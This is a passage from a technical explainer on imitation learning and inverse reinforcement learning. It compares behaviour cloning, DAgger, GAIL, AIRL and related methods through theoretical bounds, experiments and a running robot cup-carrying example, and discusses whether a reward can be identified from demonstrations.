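The side effects arise because the programs implicitly give a reward of zero after an attempt ends. If D is 0.5 everywhere and the attempt with the cup ends at the desk, route C earns 8 × 0.69 = 5.5, B earns 4.2 and A earns 2.8, so the robot earns the most by taking the longest route. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating "finished" as a state with its own learned reward. If the cup's time on the desk also earns 0.69 a step, all three routes total 5.5 over eight steps, which removes the bias.

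"Discriminator-Actor-Critic" (DAC) tested how much the bias can matter by freezing an untrained discriminator at 0.5 and using no demonstrations. In the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to hop without falling over, a learner with this constant reward scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved. Some of GAIL's success on such tasks may therefore come from a hidden bonus for each step the robot stays upright. The same per-step bonus was harmful on a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly. Given 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the uncorrected method failed completely, while DAC learned the task quickly.

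### Starting where the expert has been

A replay buffer helps the learner get more out of each trial but doesn't help it find good states, so the exponential worst case remains. In 2023, Swamy and colleagues addressed this problem by starting each trial in a state picked at random from the demonstrations. The learner takes a random action there, then follows its current policy to the end of the trial. It only has to learn which action is best from that state, without first searching for a way to reach it.

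The number of interactions in each round then grows no faster than T³|A|²/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the error that the developer will accept. For three actions and 20 steps, T³|A|² is 72,000, compared with 3.5 billion for |A|ᵀ. The 1/ε² factor makes the total larger than 72,000, but the total now grows polynomially with the length of the task instead of exponentially.

However, always starting the learner from the expert's states can bring back compounding errors, because the learner gets no practice in the states its own early mistakes would lead to. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case its loss grows with T², as in behaviour cloning. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts from an expert state with probability α and from the normal starting point otherwise. Its guarantee is the better of two bounds, one quadratic in T with a small search and the other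 linear in T with a potentially huge search. They acknowledge that a stronger guarantee for this mixture is difficult to prove.

In simulation, FILTER found good policies faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five tasks. An α of 0.5 worked best for walking and running, but an α of 1 worked better for a four-legged robot in a large maze, where most of the difficulty is finding the way.

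A simulator can usually be set to any state, but to start a physical arm halfway along its route, someone would have to put the cup in the gripper and get the arm moving at the right speed. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) instead tests using a cloned policy to drive the robot to the starting state. This brought no visible benefit on the simulated humanoid, where cloning performed poorly.

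### Mixing the expert's data into training

In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) avoid resets on the real system by including the demonstrations in the learner's training data. Each new reward in the game only has to score the expert above the learner, so the expert usually isn't optimal for it. A learner that searches for the best policy under every such reward therefore explores behaviour far from the expert's. Ren and colleagues prove that this search is unnecessary, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert, on average, over the sequence of rewards.

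"Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presents two algorithms. HyPE trains the learner's value function on a mixture of its own trials and the expert's recordings, which contain well-rewarded behaviour that the learner would otherwise have to discover. HyPER uses the same mixture to learn a model of the dynamics, then trains the learner inside the model, where it can start from any expert state without anyone moving a real robot.

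With 64 demonstrations on simulated walking and running tasks, both methods approached the expert's performance with fewer interactions than the alternatives, including FILTER. HyPER ran for only 150,000 steps and the others for a million. The simulator replaced some of the learner's actions with random ones to make the tasks harder, because plain cloning can match the expert otherwise.

Results in the large maze were more mixed. Every earlier interactive method scored zero, including FILTER when it was trained without expert data. Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's strong maze results in 2023 had used such data. Without resets, HyPE scored above zero but did worse than behaviour cloning; with resets, it beat cloning. HyPER beat cloning without real resets, using about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE needed with them. A good model of the dynamics can therefore save a lot of practice,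 although contact with real objects is much harder to model than a simulated maze.

### A reward that changes during training

The reward in these games changes with every update of the discriminator, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it stays fixed and old experience remains valid. The reward also changed in Abbeel and Ng's loop, which is why the robot with the cup switched from A to C and then to B. A planner can recalculate a route at once, but a neural network that learns by trial and error has to correct value estimates it built up under the old reward.

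Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tree of choices with four end points. Each time the learner finds a rewarded end point, the next reward function moves the reward to a neighbouring one, and the learner has to search again. They also measured the effect in a GAIL-like method over its first 100,000 interactions. The learner slowly improved under the current reward, but the discriminator repeatedly found a new difference that widened the gap to the expert.

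The speed of the discriminator and policy updates also matters. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a discriminator that trains too little gives noisy rewards, which the policy can exploit. If the discriminator becomes too confident, a few pairs can dominate an update, because −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. It is 2.3 at D = 0.9 and 6.9 at D = 0.999. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that AIRL's updates may never settle or may settle on a poor solution, and that the policy may collapse onto a narrow part of the expert's behaviour.

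Developers have several partial remedies. DAC recalculates the reward of an old trial with the latest discriminator each time it uses that trial. It also uses a gradient penalty to keep the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, still relies on a gradient penalty. Its discriminator learns to output +1 for short windows of reference motion and −1 for windows of the robot's own motion, and the resulting reward is one term in the total reward.

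Other work from 2025 and 2026 changes different parts of the loop. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns language models rather than robots, uses replay buffers, updates the discriminator several times per policy update, and caps the size of rewards. *FM-IRL* (2025) adds a module that regularizes the policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) drops the adversarial game and limits how much the reward can change in one update, much as TRPO limits changes to the policy.

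*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that most earlier fixes concentrated on the discriminator, and it studies the formula that turns the discriminator's output D into a reward. GAIL's formula mainly rewards pairs that the learner visits too rarely, while AIRL's also penalizes pairs that it visits too often. The paper proposes using a program to search for a better formula, judging each candidate by how close the trained policy comes to the expert.

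But stable training doesn't guarantee a useful reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, includes a GAIL run of about five million steps with several stabilizing measures, such as freezing the discriminator at times. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give. By both metrics, the learner was almost indistinguishable from the expert, yet it played badly.

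When the researchers probed the discriminator, they found that its output fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball. It had learned a real feature of expert play, which was also part of the expert's hand-written reward. But the output varied so little that it gave the policy almost no signal to learn from. The paper suggests using such a discriminator to find terms for a hand-written reward, even when the discriminator itself fails as a reward.

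## Does theory show that inferring a reward beats copying?

The game between a policy and a discriminator comes with a guarantee about the learner's total reward. Swamy and colleagues proved it in 2021 by describing cloning, DAgger and IRL as three versions of one game. In each version, the learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the function of states and actions whose average differs most between the learner and the expert. Statisticians call such an average a moment, so if the opponent can find no difference, the learner has matched the expert's moments. Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations are one example of moments.

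### Rewards and action values

In the IRL version, the opponent proposes a reward function. The game compares the average reward over the learner's own attempts with the average over the expert's.

The cloning and DAgger versions use action values instead. An action's value is the total reward from taking it now and following some policy afterwards. In each version, the imitation gap, J(expert) − J(learner), equals a different sum. The cloning version adds up, over the states the expert visits, how much better the expert's action is than the learner's if the learner continues from there. This sum needs only recordings of the expert. The DAgger version adds up the same kind of difference over the states the learner visits, but assumes the expert takes over afterwards, so it needs an expert who can answer queries.

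| Method | What the learner matches | Whose states | Bound on the imitation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | Action values, if the learner carries on | The expert's | Order εT² |
| IRL | Rewards | Both | Order εT |
| DAgger | Action values, if the expert takes over | The learner's | Order εuT |

Here T is the horizon, u is the recoverability of the task, and ε is how far the learner is from winning its game. Swamy and colleagues also constructed tasks where cloning and IRL lose as much as their bounds allow, so no algorithm for the same game can improve on the bounds in those two rows in general.

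The functions used to compare the learner with the expert matter, as well as the states in which they are compared. In a toy drone task, the expert passed trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger fitted the average of the two actions and flew into the first tree, even with the expert's corrections. A variant that scored only whether the drone swerved out of the way, in either direction, got through the forest.

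### Why the error in the IRL game is linear

The short proof for IRL uses a game in which a learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses a reward. It assumes that the learner can choose the expert's policy and that the opponent can choose the expert's true reward. The payoff is the amount per step by which the expert outscores the learner under the opponent's reward, which the learner tries to minimize and the opponent tries to maximize. At an approximate equilibrium, neither player can improve by more than ε/2 by changing strategy alone.

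1. The learner could switch to the expert's policy, which would make the payoff zero. Switching gains at most ε/2, so the current payoff is at most ε/2.
2. The opponent could switch to any other reward, but this would raise the payoff by at most ε/2. The learner is therefore at most ε per step worse than the expert under every reward in the opponent's set.
3. The true reward is in that set, so over T steps the learner loses at most εT.

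(Swamy and colleagues halve the rewards, so their bound is 2εT.) As with feature matching, nobody has to know the true reward, and the reward the opponent finally chooses need not resemble it. The size of the state space doesn't matter either.

However, the proof assumes that the learner has already found the equilibrium. A learner that matches actions on a fixed set of states can consider each step separately. With three actions and 20 steps, it has 60 options to consider, while an IRL learner may have to search billions of whole sequences.

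### One policy with three values of ε

The table's rows measure ε differently, so they don't directly show that IRL is better than cloning. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a cliff at the start, and the learner has a 0.1 probability of falling off with its first action. If it falls, that action and each of the remaining 99 steps add 1 to its loss, because it can't climb back up. The expert never falls, so the learner's expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

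| Method | How the game scores this policy | ε | Resulting bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | A disagreement of 0.1 at one step in 100 | 0.001 | εT² = 10 |
| IRL | An extra cost of 0.1 at every step | 0.1 | εT = 10 |
| DAgger | A disagreement of 0.1 at one step in 100, with u = 100 | 0.001 | εuT = 10 |

All three bounds give the same loss for the same policy. IRL's row looks better only if its ε is also 0.001, which would require the learner to cut its risk of falling from one attempt in ten to one in a thousand. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that, in tasks where mistakes can't be repaired, keeping ε fixed may require an error rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

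The IRL game's score includes the consequences of a mistake, in this case all 100 bad steps. Whether this reduces the number of demonstrations needed depends on the task. In the team's simulations, cloning matched the expert on both tasks once it had enough data, but on the half-cheetah, their reward-matching method learned a strong policy from far less.

### When cloning has no horizon penalty

The T² in cloning's bound also depends on how the developer measures error. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with the log loss, which is already standard practice. The loss for each recorded action is log(1/π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave that action. They assume at first that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the set of candidate policies, Π, contains the expert's policy. They compare whole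 attempts instead of single steps.

1. If the learner agrees with the expert throughout an attempt, it loses nothing. If they disagree anywhere, it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. The gap is therefore at most R times the probability of any disagreement.
2. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate it.
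3. Minimizing the log loss fits the probabilities of whole trajectories. With n recordings, the probability of any disagreement shrinks in proportion to log|Π|/n, with no factor of T.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The older analysis applied log|Π|/n to the error at a single step, then multiplied by T because the error could happen at any step. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recordings, and 100 steps worth up to 1 each. With 95% confidence, the new bound is 0.85 out of a possible 100. Doubling the task's length doubles R, so the bound only doubles.

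This works only if log|Π| doesn't grow with T, which is true when a single network controls every step, as in nearly all practical systems. If each step has its own policy, the T² factor returns and DAgger can reduce it. Foster and colleagues prove that, even with a single network, there are tasks on which every imitation method has a loss of order T/n, even if it can query the expert and knows the dynamics. Corrections and practice can therefore improve on log-loss cloning only in tasks with some further structure.

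In one such structure, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second repairs whatever the first one did. Cloning has to learn the pattern, which can take a huge number of recordings, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair from a few labelled attempts. Foster and colleagues admit that this example is contrived, but it shows that corrections can help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task.

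They also tested the theory on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, where the gap between the expert's reward and the cloned policy's did not grow with the length of the task. The gap did grow on a bracket-matching task. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. In all these tests, the expert was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so the learner was certain to be able to represent the expert's policy.

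Human experts don't fully meet either assumption. People vary in what they do, like the person who took route A once and route C once. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy can grow as T², even if the learner can ask questions. It grows only linearly with T if no single action changes the eventual total by much. If the best available policy still errs at a rate of ε on the expert's states, the loss can again be of order εT².

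### Steering angles are never exactly right

Most robot commands are continuous, which raises a more basic problem. A learned policy might output a steering angle of 3.02 degrees where the expert chose 3.00. Foster and colleagues' measure counts this as a disagreement, and it happens in practically every attempt, so their guarantee no longer gives a useful bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come within about 1/n of a continuous function from n samples and still have zero probability of matching it exactly.

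An error of 0.02 degrees may be harmless if its effects fade. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore study systems in which disturbances die out exponentially, both without any control and under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic and its commands vary smoothly with the state. Even so, they construct tasks in which every smooth policy learned from recordings can have an error of order 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, which is ten seconds at 20 commands a second. (The 1.05 comes from the construction and isn't a measurement of any robot.)

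The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't be imitation. If the learner imitates well, its small errors grow exponentially in one of the systems.

This result also applies to IRL if the learner has only recordings, because inferring a reward from them doesn't reveal which system the robot is in. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the learner has access to the dynamics and the true reward is among the candidates, the policy that solves the IRL game falls short of the expert by at most twice the error in the estimated reward averages, plus a term for any entropy bonus. This bound doesn't grow exponentially. It is the strongest theoretical argument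 for IRL on robots in this literature, although it doesn't account for the trials a robot would need to find that policy.

Cloning has other ways out that don't require practice:

- A policy can commit to several actions at once, which engineers call action chunking.
- It can be a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can vary its randomness from state to state.
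- The demonstrations can cover a wider spread of states, much as ALVINN's shifted camera images did.

Simchowitz and colleagues tried the first two on a simulated version of their difficult system. Ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. In the long run, sending no commands still beat every learned policy. They also prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Sufficiently spread-out data can prevent this growth, even with ordinary cloning.

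The walker in Foster and colleagues' tests has six continuous controls, and its loss didn't grow with the horizon. So exponential growth, though a real possibility on robots, doesn't happen in every continuous task.

### No guarantee of efficient practice

If IRL's advantage comes from practice, the amount of practice matters. Starting the learner in states the expert visited makes the search manageable, but Swamy and colleagues found in 2023 that error can then grow with T² again. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can keep the search manageable and also avoid the T² error.

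Without further assumptions, theory can't show that inferring a reward beats copying. Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a learner can't reproduce the expert's policy, finding a reasonably good policy can take on the order of 2ᵀ queries to a simulator or to the expert, where T is the number of steps. This holds for some tasks with only two actions per step, and for 20 steps it comes to about a million queries. The learner in the theorem knows the true reward and can query the expert for how valuable each action would be if the expert took over afterward. An IRL learner has only recordings of the expert, so its task is at least as hard.

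Their positive result depends on the policy completeness error, ε_Π. It compares two average improvements on the learner's current policy, under a candidate reward, across the states the expert visited. The first average comes from choosing the best action in each state separately, and the second is the largest that any single available policy can achieve. ε_Π is the largest gap between them over all combinations of current policy and reward.

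Suppose a robot without a sense of touch has to push a peg into a hole. A peg jammed on the left may look the same to its camera as one jammed on the right, although the two need opposite movements. No policy that relies on the camera can get both right, and ε_Π measures what this costs. With unlimited expert data, the imitation gap of Espinosa Dice and colleagues' algorithm is at most

T²ε + Tε_Π + T√(log|ℛ| / n)

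Here ε is the error of the reinforcement learning step, |ℛ| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of reward updates. More practice can bring ε down to 1/T, which makes the first term linear in T, and more updates shrink the third term. Neither changes the second term, which is linear in T if ε_Π stays constant as T grows but can reach T² in the worst case. A developer would find ε_Π hard to check because it involves every available policy and every candidate reward.

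A later version of this work, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, separates how many demonstrations a learner needs from how much computation it needs. If the learner knows the dynamics and has a finite set of policies, an algorithm that compares them all can come close to the best one with a reasonable number of demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore provide enough information, but the comparison may take far too long.

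The same paper argues that a robot needs practice when it can't do everything the expert does. Such a robot has to make some mistakes, and it needs trials to find out which ones are serious. Starting those trials from the expert's states isn't always useful, though. A humanoid may be able to finish a backflip from halfway but be unable to reach that point. The paper therefore recommends adding starting states that a good policy for that robot could reach, taken from other recordings such as the robot's own imperfect attempts.

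### IRL as a form of maximum likelihood

Cloning with the log loss and maximum entropy IRL both end up making the recorded actions probable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out exactly how they are related. For a given reward r, it considers the policy that maximizes total reward plus β times the policy's entropy. Let V(s) be the best total available from state s, including the entropy bonus. The optimal policy p then satisfies

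β log p(a|s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. The rest takes three steps.

1. Let δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]. This is luck, the amount by which the next state turned out better than expected. Substituting it gives −β log p(aₜ|sₜ) = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ, aₜ) + δₜ.
2. Add this up over an attempt. Each value of V after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and only V(s₁) remains.
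3. Write V(s₁) as J*(r) + δ₀, where J*(r) is the best average total under r and δ₀ is the luck of the starting state.

The result is the return decomposition:

−β Σ log p(aₜ|sₜ) = [J*(r) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + Σ δₜ

The left side is the log loss multiplied by β. The square brackets contain the loss that entropy-regularized IRL minimizes, which is how far the expert's recorded total falls short of the best possible total under r. With unlimited recordings, luck averages to zero, so the two methods choose the same reward. If the dynamics and the starting state involve no chance, every δ is zero and the two methods also agree on any finite set of recordings.

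The cup example can serve as a check, with β = 1 and the fitted penalties of 1.04 per step and 2.08 per step beside the laptop. The best possible total, including the entropy bonus, is −6.02. A trip along B has a total reward of −6.24, which is 0.22 lower. The model gives B a probability of 0.8, and −log 0.8 is also 0.22.

IRL over a set of rewards is therefore log-loss cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for one of those rewards plus the entropy bonus. Conversely, cloning over any set of policies is equivalent to IRL with a reward β log p(a|s) for each policy p in the set, similar to the log-probabilities that AIRL's network f learns. Since the loss is the same, any gain from IRL in this setting has to come from ruling out policies that aren't optimal for any simple reward.

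This gain is zero in the cup example as long as the routes stay the same. The three route probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves two free numbers, and the reward also has two. IRL can therefore fit any mixture of the three routes, so it reproduced the person's 10%, 80% and 10% exactly. With 30 routes, a table of probabilities would have 29 free numbers, while the reward would still have two. IRL would exclude almost every table, including many that fit the recordings by accident.

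### How quickly the error falls

*Fast Rates* also calculates how much this restriction helps. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, different weights lead to different behaviour, and the expert maximises the reward plus the entropy bonus for some choice of weights. The paper measures how far the learner is from the expert by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that their two policies give to a trajectory. With deterministic dynamics and n recordings, this divergence falls in proportion to d/n. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, and the paper proves a matching lower bound, so no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate.

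By this measure, the table for 30 routes needs about 14 times as many recordings as the two-feature reward. But Foster and colleagues prove the same d/n rate for a cloned policy built from d suitable features, so a developer who can write down such a policy gains nothing statistically from inferring a reward. That is possible for the cup, where the task depends on one choice at the counter. In a long task, the right action depends on what lies many steps ahead, and a simple reward can require a very complicated policy. IRL finds that policy through planning or practice, using information about the dynamics that ordinary cloning lacks.

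If the restriction is wrong, for example because the person chose among the 30 routes partly for the view, more recordings won't remove the error, whereas a cloned table would eventually match the right frequencies. *Fast Rates* therefore recommends IRL when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when the policy is simple but no candidate reward produces it. That advice doesn't consider how much computation each method needs.

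The 1/n rate improves on the 1/√n rate of earlier IRL results, but it applies to squared quantities. The error in the laptop penalty itself falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. When the dynamics are random, the equivalence on finite data no longer holds, and the maximum likelihood version of IRL may have several local optima. Nobody yet knows whether any entropy-regularized IRL algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in that case. The paper contains no experiments.

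### Assumptions that favour each method

| Assumption | Method favoured | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A finite set of actions, a consistent expert, and one network that can represent the expert | Cloning with log loss | Its loss grows only linearly with T, and no other method does better in general |
| Separate policies for each step, repairable mistakes, and an expert on call | DAgger | It replaces a factor of T with the recoverability u |
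| Behaviour that is hard to copy but easy to correct | DAgger | The learner can skip the hard part and learn the repair |
| Continuous actions and recordings only | Cloning with action chunks, diffusion policies or more varied data | IRL without trials has the same exponential worst case as plain cloning |
| Continuous actions, known dynamics or affordable trials, and the true reward among the candidates | IRL | The learner can see where its errors lead |
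| A learner that can't do everything the expert does, with a small ε_Π | IRL | Trials show which unavoidable mistakes are costly |
| A simple reward on known features and a complicated policy | IRL | Fewer numbers to estimate from the same recordings |
| A simple policy that no candidate reward explains | Cloning | IRL would exclude the right answer |
| Long tasks with few clues along the way and no good simulator | Cloning or DAgger | The search that IRL needs can grow exponentially with T |

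## Can the expert's actual goal be recovered?

Bounds on the imitation gap apply under the conditions in which the expert gave the demonstrations, and a learner can satisfy them even if it has inferred the wrong reward. A robot that has to act under other conditions needs to recover more of the true reward. Economists face the same problem when they predict the effect of a new law. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so economists couldn't tell from past records how buyers would respond to a cut. Instead, they estimated what buyers wanted and used that to calculate their response. In the model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut CO₂ emissions.

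Doing the same with a cup is difficult for a robot because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and people don't always do what serves their goals.

### A rug beside the laptop

Suppose a rug lies next to the laptop in the cup example, so the two steps of route A that pass the laptop also cross the rug. The person might avoid route A because of either one. The best-fitting penalties were 1.04 for each step and 2.08 for each step beside the laptop, but the 2.08 is now the combined penalty for the laptop and the rug. The ten trips determine only this total, not how much of it is due to each object.

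Then the robot moves to a second room, where the rug and the laptop are far apart. Two routes of equal length lead to the desk. One has a single step beside the laptop, and the other has a single step on the rug.

| Reward for a step beside the laptop | Reward for a step on the rug | Routes A, B and C in the first room | Rug route against laptop route in the second room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
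| −2.08 | 0 | 10%, 80%, 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 0 | −2.08 | 10%, 80%, 10% | 1 to 8 |
| −1.04 | −1.04 | 10%, 80%, 10% | 1 to 1 |
| −4.16 | +2.08 | 10%, 80%, 10% | 512 to 1 |

A robot that only has to work in the first room can use any of these rewards. Each leads it to match the person's average features, so the feature-matching guarantee holds. In the second room, the first two rewards lead to opposite choices.

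Researchers call the set of all rewards that fit the observed behaviour the *feasible set*. Its contents depend on the behavioural model, which here makes better routes exponentially more likely. A method that must return one reward needs a rule for choosing from the set. Minimising the sum of squared weights would select the third row, and minimising the sum of absolute weights would leave the first three rows tied, but neither rule is based on what the person cares about.

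A million more trips in the first room wouldn't change this. One trip in the second room makes one of the first two rewards eight times as probable relative to the other, and two trips along the same route make it 64 times as probable.

### What a policy leaves open

Better features would not remove the problem, because some of the ambiguity comes from how rewards add up over time. The best-known case is *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. AIRL's second network learns a term like this.

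Without a rug, and with γ = 1, the four steps of route A have rewards of −1.04, −3.12, −3.12 and −1.04. If Φ is −4.16 at the first point of the route, −2.08 at the second and 0 everywhere else, the rewards become −5.20, −1.04, −1.04 and −1.04. The total is still −8.32, but the whole laptop penalty now falls on the first step, before the cup is near the laptop.

That does no harm until the room changes. Suppose somebody rearranges the furniture so that the paths cross after their first points, and setting off along B now leads past the laptop. A robot whose reward attaches these numbers to actions will still avoid setting off along A, so it will set off along B and carry the cup past the laptop without extra penalty. Fu and colleagues argue more generally that a shaped reward that was harmless under the old dynamics may no longer be harmless once an action leads somewhere else.

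Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a known policy. They assume that the expert maximizes total reward plus λ times the policy's entropy, so every action has some probability. For any function v of the state, there is then exactly one reward that produces the policy π and makes v the value of each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

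The policy determines the first term, and v can be anything. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each square.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ log π(a|s). Under this reward, the person likes setting off along B and doesn't care where it leads. The real person may care about the outcome, such as keeping coffee off a keyboard. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty of IRL as separating an action's immediate reward from the value of the future it leads to.

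More varied evidence can do this. The table lists what remains unknown if the robot has unlimited data and the right behavioural model.

| Evidence or assumption | What remains unknown about the reward |
| --- | --- |
| One environment | One number for each state |
| The same reward in two sufficiently different environments | A constant |
| The same reward with two discount rates, if the value functions can be told apart | A constant |
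| A deadline, a known final reward, and sufficiently varied ways to reach every state | A constant |
| Deterministic dynamics, a reward that depends only on the state, and sufficiently linked states | A constant |

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in these settings, so each of the last four rows is as good as knowing the reward. The second row works because the unknown reward f is the same in both environments. Subtracting one formula from the other removes f and leaves equations for the two value functions. With 100 squares and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. But if the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly the same, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

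A deadline helps because later choices depend on fewer future rewards. With one step left, there are no unknown future rewards, so the expert's choice shows how the immediate rewards compare. Earlier choices can then show how the states compare.

The last row is close to the condition Fu and colleagues gave for AIRL. Cao and colleagues found that the original condition didn't specify the role of actions precisely enough, and proved a necessary and sufficient version.

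### A gripper that slips

The ambiguity is larger if the reward can depend on the state an action happens to lead to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the changes to a reward that would leave different kinds of data unchanged. For a noisily rational expert, these are potential-based shaping and any change that keeps the average reward of each action the same.

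Suppose someone trains a robot with a gripper that slips on one move in ten, then replaces it with a worn one that slips on half its moves.

| Reward if the cup is held | Reward if it slips | Average with the first gripper | Average with the worn gripper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −11.1 | +90 | −1 | +39 |

An expert working with the first gripper would behave identically under all three rewards. With the worn gripper, the third reward makes every move attractive because any move might spill the coffee. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the dynamics change, because for any set of average rewards in the new environment, some reward function produces those averages and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. They conclude that demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee anything about performance in another, even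 if the two environments differ only slightly.

This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If a developer assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action, the three rows become one and only the shaping remains. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the task, and in this task the spill is what matters.

The same analysis by Skalse and colleagues is reassuring about imitation. They find that most kinds of data they studied, including demonstrations from even a perfectly optimal expert, contain enough information to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from.

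### Moving a learned reward to a new body

Fu and colleagues tested directly whether a learned reward still works when the dynamics change. They first generated small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the only reward came from acting in one particular state. When they restricted the learned reward to depend on the state alone, AIRL recovered the true reward, which led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics. Without the restriction, AIRL learned a shaped version that did little better than random choice once the dynamics changed.

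Next, they trained on a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forward, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The changed ant needs a different gait, so copying the old movements doesn't work. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| What the researchers moved to the changed ant | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |
| Reward from a whole-trajectory discriminator, which may depend on the action | −44.8 |
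| Reward from a whole-trajectory discriminator, state only | −43.4 |
| AIRL's reward, state only | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn towards its goal and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant had run sideways. GAIL's policy had been nearly optimal on the original body but did not move the new one forward.

This is the clearest experimental case of an inferred reward enabling something a copied policy couldn't do. But a policy trained on the inferred reward earned only 41% of what one trained on the true reward did. The experts were also programs trained on a known reward, and the researchers chose a task where a state-only reward makes sense.

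### Planning with an average reward

Sometimes a developer can't collect more data and has no grounds for restricting the reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the strategies for this case into three groups. Many methods take any reward from the feasible set, with no assurance that it is the right one. Others protect against the worst reward in the set, which is hard to compute and can make the robot too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the third, a policy that does well on average over the set.

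The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally can provably favour some expert policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Adjusting the range so that every policy is equally likely in advance corrects this and gives the average a simple formula. For an optimal expert, the average is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For an entropy-maximizing expert, it is log π(a|s).

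The second formula is the reward from Cao and colleagues' theorem with v set to zero. It is also the reward AIRL learns before the developer splits its network in two. So the average of all the candidate goals is a reward for repeating the expert's actions.

In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the expert moves right for a few squares on a 10-by-10 grid and then stops. In a new grid, each action moves the agent in the opposite direction. The policy planned with the average reward repeats the expert's actions in the same squares as far as possible. An expert who wanted to reach a certain square would have taken the opposite action.

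They also prove that planning with the average is optimal in the original environment if the behavioural model is right. In new environments, using the average is principled when nothing else is known, but the average contains no new information about the goal. In the rug example, a symmetric average puts 1.04 on each object and leaves the robot indifferent between them.

### Choosing what to watch

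If a demonstration in a second room would settle the question, the robot or its developer can ask for one. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person whose preferences stay fixed while the tasks change. Each task adds a known reward, such as points for parking a car, to the person's unknown preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers.

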